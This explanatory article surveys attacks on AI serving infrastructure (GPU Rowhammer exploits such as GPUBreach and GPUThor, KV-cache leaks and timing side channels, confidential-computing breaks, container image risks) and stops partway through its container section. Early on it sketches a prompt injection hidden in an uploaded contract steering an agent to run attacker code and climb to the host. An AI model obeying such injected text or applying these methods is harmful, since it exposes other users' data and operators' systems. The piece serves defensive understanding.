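# Security threats to the compute, container and model layers of AI systems, and how attacks cross between them

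## What are the layers of an AI system?

An AI service such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of a trained model and a lot of ordinary software around it, running on machines often shared with other customers. For security purposes, it helps to divide this into three layers. The compute layer consists of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, their memory, drivers and firmware, and the machines that house them. The container layer consists of the packages in which operators ship software and the systems that start them and distribute them across many machines. The model and tool layer consists of the model's files, the server that runs the model, and the programs that let the model search documents, execute code or send messages.

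Each layer has its own flaws, and an attacker can move between layers. Someone who gets in at the top with a cleverly worded document might end up with data from GPU memory, if each step gives enough access for the next. Security people call such a sequence an attack chain. Whether a chain works depends on the details of the system, so it helps to look at a specific one.

### A document assistant

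Imagine a law firm that runs an assistant for its documents. A lawyer uploads some files, types a question and gets an answer.

The program that does the work is an agent, meaning it calls a language model in a loop. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent sends the model a list of tools (functions that the agent can run), carries out whatever tool call comes back, and feeds the result into the next prompt. The harm a bad tool call does depends on what the tools can reach. The law firm's agent has two tools. One fetches files from the firm's document store, and the other runs short programs that the model writes, for example to add up a column of invoices.

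The agent and the code it executes run in a container. A container is a running application to which the operating system gives its own restricted view of the machine, so that it can ordinarily see and affect only itself. It starts from a container image, which is a package of files and settings, and runs on a host, which is the machine with its operating system. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) advises developers to put only the application's own programs and libraries in the image. Everything else comes from the host's operating-system kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Privilege is what a system permits a program or a user to do, and this kernel has more of it than any other part of the operating system. All ordinary containers on a host share the same kernel.

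A second container holds the gateway, a service that routes requests to several models and keeps the access keys for them. A third holds the inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it. The inference server uses the GPU through the driver, the software the operating system uses to control a device. The code that runs on the GPU is a GPU program (NVIDIA calls it a CUDA kernel, which is unrelated to the operating-system kernel).

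The law firm shares the GPU with a drug company. A cloud company owns the machine and rents part of the GPU to the drug company, which runs its own GPU programs from its own container. The law firm and the drug company are tenants, meaning customers or workloads that share hardware or software with others.

An orchestrator, the system that decides which machine each container runs on, has put all of these containers on one machine. This arrangement is cheap and keeps the example small, but it isn't required, and a cautious operator would run the agent's code on a different machine.

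### One request from end to end

The lawyer uploads a supplier's contract and a spreadsheet of invoices, and asks whether the firm has paid more than the contract allows.

The agent assembles a prompt from the firm's standing instructions, the question, the text of the contract and the list of tools. At this stage, the prompt is in the ordinary memory of the agent's container, along with one credential, an internal token that identifies the assistant to the gateway. Because the contract came from outside the firm, it could contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to give one.

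Next the prompt goes to the gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway in detail. Callers hold only an internal credential. The gateway checks it, identifies the model the caller wants, confirms that the caller may use it, and attaches the model vendor's key, which it never returns to the caller. Some requests go to outside vendors and others to models that PayPal hosts on rented cloud machines. The imaginary law firm also uses both kinds of model.

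All of this happens with the prompt in plain text. The encrypted connection from the agent ends at the gateway, and a second one begins there. As Xie and colleagues stress, the gateway's memory therefore holds the prompt, the response and every tool input and output for as long as the request lasts. The keys are held there too. PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models, so one break-in could expose a great deal. In March 2026, two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for gateways, sent cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords to an attacker's server, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* on the Mozilla.ai blog.

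The gateway picks the firm's own model and forwards the prompt to the inference server, which runs partly on the host's main processor (the CPU) and partly on the GPU. The CPU side schedules requests, groups them into batches and launches GPU programs, and has little need to read the data itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, conclude that most private data sits on the GPU while the server is working, as intermediate results and the KV cache. But the prompt has to pass through the host's memory to reach the GPU, and they warn that an attacker who has compromised the serving software could easily take user data from there.

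The model weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, are already in GPU memory. The inference server copied them there from the model's files when it started, and every request uses the same copy.

The KV cache is different for each request. To produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), the model needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token before it. The server stores these lists in the cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the server reserves one large stretch of GPU memory when it starts and divides it into fixed-size blocks. A table records which blocks belong to which request.

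Two requests that begin with the same words can share blocks. Suppose the first request occupies blocks 0 and 1, and a second request has the same opening. The second request shares block 0 and gets a new block 2 for the part that differs. The server records that block 0 now has two users, and neither may write to it. At the law firm, every prompt opens with the same standing instructions, so different lawyers' requests would share those blocks. When GPU memory runs short, the server can also move blocks to the host's memory and fetch them back when a later prompt has the same opening. So although the KV cache is usually on the GPU, a copy of a client's contract, in the form of keys and values, may also be in host memory.

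The model's first output is a tool call containing a short program to add up the invoices. It travels back through the gateway, again in plain text, and the agent runs the program in its container. The program has the container's privileges, so it can read the uploaded files and, unless someone has separated them, the internal token. The total goes into a second prompt, the server reuses the KV cache for the part it has already processed, and the lawyer gets an answer. The vendors' keys never leave the gateway. The cache blocks may well stay in GPU memory after the request ends, in case another prompt begins the same way.

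### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, so something has to check whatever crosses it. Its position depends on whom the designer suspects. Shi and colleagues built two versions of their protection for user data. In the first, they trust the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) but not the inference server, which an outsider may have taken over. In the second, they also distrust the operating system and the hypervisor, because the attacker might be an administrator at the cloud company. Xie and colleagues suspect the gateway's operator.

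In the law firm's deployment, the boundary between the model and tool layer and the container layer lies where a running process, with files and a network connection, acts on the model's text output. The agent enforces part of this boundary through the tools it offers and the arguments it accepts. The container's settings enforce the rest by limiting what the code can access once it is running. Kubernetes (2026), the project behind the most common orchestrator, is developing an environment called Agent Sandbox because agents write and execute code, and there is often no reason to trust that code.

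The boundary between the container and compute layers consists mainly of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating-system kernel to do things like open a file or start another program. The kernel enforces this boundary. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend listing the permitted system calls for each container and keeping containers away from the directories that the host's security depends on. Every ordinary container on a host relies on the same kernel, so a flaw in it may expose them all.

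Operators can add a second barrier between a container and the host's operating-system kernel. The Agent Sandbox documentation describes gVisor, which intercepts a container's system calls and handles them in a substitute kernel, so the container never interacts directly with the host's kernel. Agent Sandbox also supports Kata Containers, which runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Containers that use a GPU are harder to isolate because they must communicate with the GPU's driver, part of which normally runs inside the host's kernel.

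The boundary between the compute layer and the model and tool layer runs through the inference server. Two lawyers' requests sit side by side in GPU memory, and the server's table of blocks keeps them separate. Cheong and colleagues point out that the GPU treats the whole KV cache as a single allocation, so reading the wrong block looks like any other legal read. The boundary therefore holds as long as the server tracks the blocks without bugs. The separation between the law firm and the drug company depends instead on the driver and the GPU itself.

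The layers also differ in what attackers want from them, who can attack them, and how quickly defenders can fix flaws.

| Layer | Worth stealing | Who can attack it | How long a repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tool | Prompts, documents, access keys, model files | Anyone whose text reaches the model; anyone who can connect to the gateway or inference server | Shortest for a rule or setting; much longer if the model needs retraining |
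| Container | Tokens and passwords inside containers, the orchestrator's credentials | Code in any container on the host; anyone who can alter an image | As long as it takes to rebuild the image and replace the containers, often days |
| Compute | Model weights, KV cache, other tenants' data | Other tenants, administrators, people with physical access | Longer for drivers and firmware, which may need a restart; a flaw in the chip can last as long as the chip |

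The last column is a rough ordering, not a measurement, but some evidence supports it. Sasidharan and colleagues report that an administrator at PayPal can add a restriction at the gateway by changing data, without deploying new software. Operators replace a running container with a new one built from an updated image instead of repairing it, and Chandramouli and colleagues describe organisations that went from quarterly releases to weekly or daily ones. A fast release process helps only once somebody has written the fix, and only on systems that somebody still maintains.

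### The 2024 survey's layers

Other researchers divide AI systems into different layers. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the threats to compound AI systems, which are built from several models, tools and databases. It divides these systems into application, software and hardware layers. The application layer holds the models, the databases they retrieve knowledge from, and the tools that agents use. The software layer holds the frameworks, packages and libraries underneath, and the hardware layer holds the processors, memory and network.

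Their application layer falls within the model and tool layer, and their hardware layer falls within the compute layer. Their software layer divides into three parts. Their list of vulnerable software includes Ollama and TorchServe, which serve models and belong to the model and tool layer, and Kubernetes, which belongs to the container layer. They also count GPU drivers and firmware as software, but these belong to the compute layer.

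The schemes differ because they have different purposes. Sorting by application, software and hardware shows what kind of component has the flaw. Tracing an attack chain also requires knowing where the flaw puts the attacker, and flaws in a GPU driver and a Python framework put an attacker in very different places, though both are software flaws. The survey's list also covers containers rather thinly, with two entries for Kubernetes and none for a container runtime, the program that starts containers and sets up their isolation.

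### Three types of attacker

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, sorts attackers by what they can reach. A remote attacker can send queries or add files to a database but cannot see inside the system. A privileged attacker controls part of the system. This attacker might have access to a model's weights or training data, administrator's rights over the database, control of the scheduler, or a hijacked collection of tools that sends the agent's calls to a malicious tool. A hardware attacker exploits the machine itself, using precise timers, performance counters (which record events such as memory accesses) or, in the extreme case, instruments attached to the equipment.

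An attacker can move from one type to the next. A remote attacker can become a privileged one by exploiting a software flaw with a crafted query. A privileged attacker who gains access to performance counters or precise timers, for instance by breaking out of a virtual machine, can then attack the hardware.

The supplier who wrote the contract has less access than a remote attacker, since he can't query the assistant, but his text reaches the model. If a sentence hidden in the contract gets the agent to run code he chose, he controls a container and counts as a privileged attacker. If that code escapes to the host with enough privilege to use the performance counters or the driver, he becomes a hardware attacker.

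The drug company, by contrast, would never need to climb through the layers, because it rents access to the GPU and can already run programs on it. Banerjee and colleagues work through an attack by a similar adversary in 2026. This adversary has no administrator rights or physical access, but uses the system's public interface and runs a workload on the same physical machine. Their 2024 survey had four types of adversary because it separated digital access to hardware from physical access. That older distinction is more useful for a shared cloud GPU, because a tenant can time its neighbour's memory accesses but can't enter the building to attach a probe.

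## How can data on a GPU be stolen or corrupted?

The drug company can run any program on the GPU it shares with the law firm. Virtual memory is the main protection keeping those programs away from the firm's documents, and it also separates programs on an ordinary computer.

### How a GPU keeps programs apart

A GPU program uses only virtual addresses for its data. A unit on the chip translates each one into a physical address, the data's real location, by looking it up in a page table. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes these tables on NVIDIA cards, where every process that uses the GPU has its own set. Each entry holds the number of a physical page (4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB of memory) and some flags, which show, for example, whether the program may write to the page and whether the page is in GPU memory or the host's. The drug company's tables have no entry for any of the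 law firm's pages, so its programs have no address that leads to them.

The driver fills in these tables, allocates GPU memory and passes commands to the card. It runs inside the host's operating-system kernel, where ordinary programs can't tamper with it. The tables are less safe because they are stored in GPU memory, on the same chips as the tenants' data, and the GPU follows whatever an entry contains, even if the entry has changed since the driver wrote it.

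Operators can share a GPU between tenants in several ways. With time slicing, the GPU alternates between tenants' programs while all the tenants' data stays in memory. With NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), programs from several processes run at the same time on different parts of the chip. In both cases, only the page tables separate the tenants' memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA offers mainly on data-centre cards, divides the hardware itself, so each tenant gets its own compute units and portion of the memory.

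How a GPU is shared can affect whether an attack works. GPUBreach, an attack that Lin and colleagues built, works under time slicing and MPS. They list whether it works under MIG as unknown, and they expect it to fail when several virtual machines take turns on one GPU, because that setup turns off a memory feature the attack needs.

### Data left behind

Page tables control who can currently access a piece of memory, but they don't erase what the last user left in it. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, an attack on GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs didn't clear local memory, a small, fast store on the chip that GPU programs use as scratch space, so one program could read what another had left there. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.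 The NVIDIA cards they tested didn't leak in this way.

Host memory has a similar problem that looks harder to fix. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a random marker in each prompt, sent the prompts to llama.cpp (an inference server popular on personal computers), and searched the server's memory after it answered. Every request they measured left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. They then had twelve tenants use the same server one after another, searched its memory once at the end, and could still read prompts from 11 of them.

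The server makes the copies during ordinary text handling, as it parses the request, inserts the prompt into a template and moves growing strings to larger blocks of memory. Each step can leave an old copy behind, and the memory allocator keeps the freed space for reuse without wiping it.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried clearing the KV cache and some of the other structures that hold prompts. The number of copies fell from 110 to 78, and the amount of recoverable text fell from about 10.8 MB to 3.4 MB. They could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12 tenants, because one surviving copy is enough. Clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6% on each of the four models they tested, so the harder problem seems to be finding every place where the prompt has been.

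The twelve-tenant test is limited evidence for the law firm's case, because it ran only once and entirely on the CPU. In a smaller test, with part of a model moved to a GPU, prompts still remained in host memory, including those from earlier requests. This makes sense, since the host handles the text whichever chip does the arithmetic. The study doesn't cover servers built for data centres, which may handle strings differently. It also assumes the attacker is another program running under the same user account as the server. The drug company therefore couldn't carry out this attack from its own container, but someone who had broken into the inference server's container could.

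Data on a data-centre server may also have to be erased from more places. One block of the KV cache can be in GPU memory, host memory and a remote store at the same time, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management. Erasing only the GPU's copy would leave the data in the other two locations.

### Data mixed up between requests

An inference server can also leak one user's data to another while the data is still in use. Ibrahim and colleagues found a simple case in llama.cpp, whose server has an optional feature for saving a conversation's state and restoring it later. The server checked that whoever asked for a restore had a valid access key, but not that the saved conversation belonged to them. One user restored another's conversation in all 200 attempts. When asked to continue the conversation, the models repeated the victim's secret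 in 126 of the 200 attempts. Two of the models did so every time, while a third did so once in 50 attempts.

Bugs in KV cache management are harder to spot. Cheong and colleagues found 29 memory-safety bugs in the repair histories of two widely used inference servers, 7 in vLLM and 22 in SGLang. Their checking tool then found 8 more that nobody had reported.

At the law firm, one of the old bugs would make the server free the cache block with the firm's standing instructions when a lawyer's request finished. The server should keep that block, because the next prompt will start with the same instructions. A second lawyer's request would then get the block and write part of her client's contract into it. The server would still treat the block as holding the standing instructions, so when a third lawyer asked a question, the model would read part of the second lawyer's contract instead of the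 instructions.

In another bug, the server moved a request's writing position back into a block that other requests were sharing, so the request overwrote their data. In a third, the server should have fetched two blocks from host memory but fetched only one. It recorded both as ready, so the model read whatever the other block contained. Nine of the 29 bugs involve reading blocks, or parts of blocks, that had not been filled.

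Ordinary memory checkers miss all this because they look for accesses outside the memory a program has allocated, and the entire KV cache is one allocation. The tool from Cheong and colleagues keeps its own record of which request may use each block and which entries the server has written. It caught all 29 old bugs. With one mid-sized model, it slowed token generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. They intend it for testing during development, so a bug that reaches a live service would probably just make some answers slightly worse.

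It's less clear how much an attacker could gain. The leaked data is a list of keys and values, not text, and an attacker who wants a particular client's contract would have to trigger the right bug at the right moment. None of the three worked examples involves an attacker. However, the llama.cpp result shows that a model can turn someone else's cached state back into words, at least when it gets the whole conversation.

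### Rowhammer

The failures described so far come from software mistakes, but Rowhammer exploits the physics of memory chips and can work even if every program on the machine is correct.

GPU memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Each opening drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. This is normally harmless because the chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. But if a program makes the chip open the same row thousands of times before the next refresh, a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip a bit from 1 to 0, or the reverse. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that the most sensitive bits on four NVIDIA cards flipped after roughly 12,000 to 16,000 openings.

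As a countermeasure, memory makers build chips that detect rows a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. A chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the ones used in the attack.

Researchers had known about Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for over a decade when GPUHammer demonstrated it on a GPU in 2025. Most attacks since then have used the same card, the RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud providers.

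| Attack | Flips per GB on the RTX A6000 | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged a model's weights so that its accuracy fell |
| GeForge | 18 | Full control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Read other programs' keys and model weights; full control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Full control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
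| GPUThor | 114,488 | Full control of the host, with ECC on |

The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can access. ECC, or error-correcting code, adds extra bits to stored data so that the hardware can correct errors or at least detect them. All the attacks before GPUThor needed ECC to be off.

GPUThor caused many more bit flips than earlier attacks because it wasted fewer memory requests. The earlier attacks opened decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage, and when they requested the same row repeatedly in quick succession, the GPU often merged the requests into one. GPUThor identified which requests the GPU doesn't merge, and found that the chip's countermeasure acts far less often than previously assumed. It produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per GB across the four cards.

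Lin and colleagues' headline figure is an increase in bit flips of up to 23,500 times, but it compares GPUThor on the most vulnerable card with GPUHammer's published result on a different one. When they ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 to 2,602 times as many flips. That is still a very large increase, and it brings GPU memory close to the worst results on ordinary computer memory.

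### From one flipped bit to all of the memory

A random bit flip in a model's weights does some damage but reveals no data. A bit flip in a page table is much more useful to an attacker because it changes which physical memory an address maps to.

On the cards that Lin and colleagues studied for GPUBreach, the page number begins at bit 8 of a page table entry and counts in units of 4 KB, or $2^{12}$ bytes. Flipping bit $k$ of the entry therefore moves the address by

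$$2^{k-8} \times 2^{12} = 2^{k+4} \text{ bytes.}$$

A flip in bit 20 moves it by 16 MB, and a flip in bit 31 moves it by 32 GB.

Suppose the drug company causes such a flip in one of its own page table entries. One of its addresses now leads to a page the driver never gave it. That page could hold the law firm's data, but a page containing more of the drug company's own page table entries would be more useful to it. If the company can write to those entries, it can point its addresses at any page in GPU memory and access the data there.

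The attacker first has to get page tables into the right places. The driver normally keeps them in a reserved region, away from user data, but when that region is full, it puts new tables in the same memory pool as user data. An attacker can fill the region and then tell from small delays when the driver creates a new table. In six banks (sections of the memory chips), Lin and colleagues found 34 bit flips, 9 of which were in a useful position. Finding each useful flip took about three hours on average. After that, taking over the GPU's memory took less than 20 seconds.

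Researchers who could read all of a GPU's memory used that access to steal encryption keys and model weights. The keys came from an NVIDIA library that keeps them in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds at a time. Reading the entire memory takes over ten seconds, so the researchers first had to work out where the keys would appear. NVIDIA's software wipes memory after use, which is good practice but helped them here, because they could fill the free memory with a known pattern and look for pages that had turned to zeros. They recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. Model weights were an easier target because they stay in place for as long as the inference server runs.

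Changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while it was in GPU memory reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, with almost no change in speed. The models' weights were intact, so checking the weights would not have revealed the attack.

Finally, they moved from the GPU to the host. With the IOMMU on, a GPU can reach only the parts of host memory that the driver uses to communicate with it. However, the team found dozens of places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it. They altered a message that appeared to come from the GPU's own management processor, which made the driver write outside its buffer and gave them root access, meaning full control of the operating system. This part of the attack doesn't depend on a particular memory chip, and it also worked on two other cards when the researchers simulated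 the flips. It does require the attacker to already know where certain things are in the operating-system kernel's memory, which other known attacks can reveal.

Root access to the host is worse for the law firm than a neighbour who can read GPU memory, because it exposes the gateway's keys and every other container on the machine.

### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). The simplest code that works on the same principle shows how ECC helps and where it stops helping. It stores each bit as four copies, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. These are the only valid patterns, and they differ in all four positions.

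If one bit of 0000 flips, the result is 0001. The nearest valid pattern is still 0000, so the hardware restores it.

If two bits flip, the result is 0011, which is equally far from both valid patterns. The hardware can therefore detect the error but can't determine which value was correct.

If three bits of 0000 flip, the result is 0111, and the nearest valid pattern is 1111. The hardware treats this as a single-bit error, changes the remaining 0 to 1, and returns the wrong value without warning.

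Real codes protect many bits at once and are much less wasteful. NVIDIA doesn't publish the one it uses, but Lin and colleagues infer from its behaviour that each 16 bytes of data have one byte of check bits. These take up 6.25% of the memory, and ECC can slow programs by up to 10%, so some cloud providers leave it off. The provider of three of the four GPUThor cards didn't let customers turn it on.

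GPUThor could therefore test ECC only on its own A6000. As in the example, the card corrected single flips and carried on, adding one to an error counter that an administrator can use as an alarm. In four banks, the tests also produced 94 errors that the card could detect but not correct, and one triple flip. The card flipped a fourth bit in response to the triple flip and recorded a successful correction.

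The card detects a double flip and shuts down every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset before anyone can use it again. But programs already running can continue for up to 10 milliseconds and use the corrupted data in that time. Of the 94 double-flip errors, 26 were in a position that suited the page table attack, and the final steps to root access took less than a millisecond. This route worked only with the IOMMU off, because the method for getting past the IOMMU takes longer than the attacker has.

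The triple flip had no time limit because the card never detected it. Lin and colleagues used it to get root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips without triggering the card's defences took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

The evidence against ECC is real but weaker than some headlines suggest. An operator who turns on both ECC and the IOMMU is still exposed to the triple-flip route, but the evidence for that is one flip on one card. The attack also had the GPU to itself. Sharing the card with another active workload would make memory less predictable and the attack presumably harder. However, the tests covered only four banks, and the A5000 had over three times as many flips per GB as the A6000. With ECC off, the A5000 had two triple flips in four banks.

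ECC also makes denial of service easy, because every double bit flip stops the whole GPU and an attacker can keep causing them. On the A6000, these flips occurred about once an hour. If each recovery takes around 20 minutes, the machine is down for more than five hours a day.

### Which cards are at risk

A Rowhammer attacker must be able to run their own programs on the GPU. The drug company already can, but the supplier who wrote the contract would first have to find a way to do so.

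Whether bits flip also depends heavily on the card. All four GPUThor cards belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, from around 2020, and use GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues also tested newer GDDR6 cards and cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the stacked memory in the data-centre GPUs that run most large models. None of these cards produced bit flips. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published an attack that flips bits in the HBM of a working GPU.

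HBM chips aren't immune to Rowhammer, though. In 2023, Ataberk Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test board. Lin and colleagues read NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer as suggesting that several later generations may be vulnerable too. GDDR6 cards looked fairly safe with ECC on until someone found a better hammering pattern, so a failed attempt on HBM is only weak evidence that nobody will succeed.

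NVIDIA responded to GPUThor with Security Notice 5873, which The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates to 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed the guidance to its members and noted that the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier security teams normally use to track a vulnerability. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, along with the IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and limits on untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. That seems sensible, because ECC still stops all the older attacks and lengthens this one from about a minute to several days. The Next Web reports that the exploit code will become public on 15 November. Its article also implies that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the team could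 test this only on the A6000.

### Flipped bits in a shared cache

KV cache blocks shared by many requests are an obvious target for an attacker who wants to change a model's answers without taking over the machine, because one bit flip in a block affects every request that uses it.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured how much damage this could do. They changed the bits in software rather than with Rowhammer, so they could choose any bit. Each number in the cache has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for the remaining digits. Over 2,400 trials on vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model, they flipped one bit at a time and compared the model's answers before and after.

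For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the flip almost never turned the output into nonsense, but it did change some answers. In one example, the model gave "Hydrogen" or "Helium" as sample names for an atom before the flip and "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" after it. Obvious breakdowns came mainly from the top bit of the exponent, where a flip can turn an ordinary number into infinity.

The damage persisted through 24,000 further requests after the flips, because the server never rewrites a finished block while it stays in the cache. Frequently used blocks can stay there indefinitely. At the law firm, a flip in the block with the standing instructions would affect every lawyer, and none of them would have an unaffected answer to compare with.

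This is a worst case, because nobody has used Rowhammer to hit a chosen cache block, and an attacker who can't choose which bit flips can't choose the effect either. Even if they could choose the bit, the experiment shows only that answers change, not that an attacker can control how they change. An attacker with GPUBreach's level of access could rewrite the block directly instead of relying on a chance flip. As a fix, Yamamoto and Matsuura store a checksum for each shared block and verify it before the server uses the block again, which catches any single flip and had a negligible effect on speed. It would also catch some of the software bugs that overwrite shared blocks.

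### What timing gives away

A side channel reveals data indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. The shared KV cache creates one because a prompt whose opening is already in the cache gets a faster answer.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains where the leak comes from. The server looks up each block by a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. With $B$ tokens per block, the hashes are

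$$h_0 = H(\text{first } B \text{ tokens}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{ next } B \text{ tokens}).$$

Each hash includes the one before it, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. The hash doesn't depend on who sent the request. If two users send requests with the same opening, the server reuses the first user's blocks for the second, who gets a faster answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured this timing difference on llama.cpp. With one small model, the first token arrived after an average of 20 milliseconds when the prompt's opening was in the cache and 786 milliseconds when it wasn't. With each of the four models, they could perfectly separate 50 cached requests from 50 uncached ones, even over an ordinary internet connection to a distant server. Only severe simulated network congestion made the two cases harder to tell apart.

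The attacker still has to guess the text. For example, a lawyer at the firm who isn't allowed to know about a colleague's case might want to find out whether that colleague has uploaded a certain contract. The prompt begins with standing instructions that are the same for everyone, followed by the colleague's question and then the contract. The lawyer would have to guess the exact wording of the question before she could test anything about the contract. This would be much easier if the assistant put documents first. Researchers have also built attacks that recover unknown prompts by guessing a piece at a time, though these need many requests.

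Commercial services mostly deal with this by not sharing the cache between customers. According to *Where the Savings Go* (2026), they limit sharing to an organisation, workspace or account, and vLLM lets an operator add a secret value to the hash so that entries from different groups never match. Customers then lose the speed they would have gained from each other's prompts. The separation also doesn't protect people within one account, such as the two lawyers, from each other.

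A service that shares the cache can only partly hide the speed-up from a cache hit. When a request skips work because of a hit, the requests queued behind it also finish earlier. An attacker with requests in that queue can notice this even without looking at the response time of the request that hit the cache.

GPU hardware also has side channels. Lin and colleagues list earlier attacks that recovered pixels from another program's screen or the parameters of a neural network. GPUBreach itself relies on timing to find where the driver puts page tables, and GPUThor detects that ECC has repaired a bit flip when the attacker's program takes 7.6 milliseconds to finish instead of 4.5.

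### Confidential computing

Everything above assumes that the law firm trusts the cloud company, but confidential computing is for customers who don't. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the cloud company's administrators can't read it. Data is also encrypted while it travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper cards protect data in the GPU's own memory by blocking access from outside, not by encrypting it.

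The customer also needs to confirm that these protections are switched on, and does this through attestation. The hardware produces a signed report on its identity, firmware and settings, and the customer checks the signature before sending any secrets.

This encryption protects data from a snooping administrator or someone who has taken over the host's operating system, but it doesn't protect the law firm's users from each other. The inference server runs inside the protected area and processes the data unencrypted, so encryption doesn't help if the server mixes up two requests. The cache timing leak also remains, because encryption doesn't change how long an answer takes.

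Some attacks target confidential computing itself. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of NVIDIA's system by Zhongshu Gu and colleagues as finding that the message queues between the CPU and the GPU can leak information even in confidential mode. The messages' contents are encrypted, but some of their metadata isn't. It is unknown whether GPUBreach would work in confidential mode. The memory feature it needs is available there, but most cards that support confidential computing use HBM.

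A more serious failure of attestation came in October 2025, when university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a probe placed between a server's processor and its memory modules. The encryption on these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used the repeats to recover the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could forge a report showing that a model was running on a protected NVIDIA GPU when it had no protection. The attacker has to open the server to attach the probe. The cloud company, which confidential computing is supposed to guard against, can do this.

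## How can a container image take over its host?

A customer who can supply a container image has sometimes had a much quicker way to gain root on the host than the Rowhammer researchers, who needed hours or days of preparation to do it from a GPU program. The software that starts containers runs with high privilege and handles files and settings that the customer wrote. The drug company supplies its own image, so a flaw in that software could expose the law firm.

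An image can also do harm without breaking out of its container. It may contain malicious or outdated software, or passwords that its builder thought they had deleted.

### What an image contains

The main parts of an image are its file layers, a configuration and a manifest, according to Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification*. (The Open Container Initiative, or OCI, maintains the standard image format.) Each layer is an archive of the files that one build step added or changed. The image for the law firm's inference server might have a layer for a basic Linux system, then one each for Python, NVIDIA's libraries and the server itself. When a container starts, the runtime stacks the layers into what looks like a single file system and puts an empty writable layer on top.

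The configuration holds the start command and environment variables, which are named settings that programs read at startup. The manifest lists the configuration and every layer by hash.

According to OCI Playground's *OCI image spec*, a host finds an image by name, downloads it, checks the hashes, perhaps checks a signature, and unpacks it. The name usually ends in a tag such as a version number, and the publisher can move the tag to a different image at any time. An operator who wants the same image every time must request it by the manifest's hash. The manifest contains the hashes of everything else in the image, so changing one byte anywhere would change the manifest's hash.

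A matching hash only shows that the image arrived unaltered, and a valid signature only shows that someone with the publisher's key approved it. If the law firm had built its gateway image in March 2026 and unknowingly included one of the tampered LiteLLM versions, it would have signed the image itself, and the image would have passed both checks.

Some operators also restrict where images come from. *GPUnion* (2025) describes a campus GPU-sharing system that verifies each image's hash and keeps a list of trusted base images, the ready-made layers on which people build their own images. This keeps out images from unknown sources, but someone still has to decide which base images to trust.

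### Why AI images are hard to vet

Operators usually check an image with a scanner, which lists the packages inside and compares them with a database of known flaws. AI images are hard to scan. They often run to several gigabytes, because they include a machine-learning framework, NVIDIA's mathematics libraries, and many Python packages with their dependencies. Much of this is compiled code that a reviewer can't easily read. A new version of one library may also break another, so teams have a reason to keep using an old image that works, even with its known flaws.

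When a container uses a GPU, a scan of its image misses some of the code that the container will run. In a typical setup, such as the one in NVIDIA's *NGC on Alibaba Virtual Machines*, the driver is on the host and the framework is in the container. But the driver also includes libraries that programs load directly, and these have to match the part of the driver inside the host's operating-system kernel. The image's builder can't know which version that will be, so the host adds the libraries when the container starts.

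An image may also carry compatibility libraries, which let software built for a newer version of CUDA work with an older driver. Two of the most serious flaws in NVIDIA's container software were in the code that handles these libraries.

### Secrets in old layers

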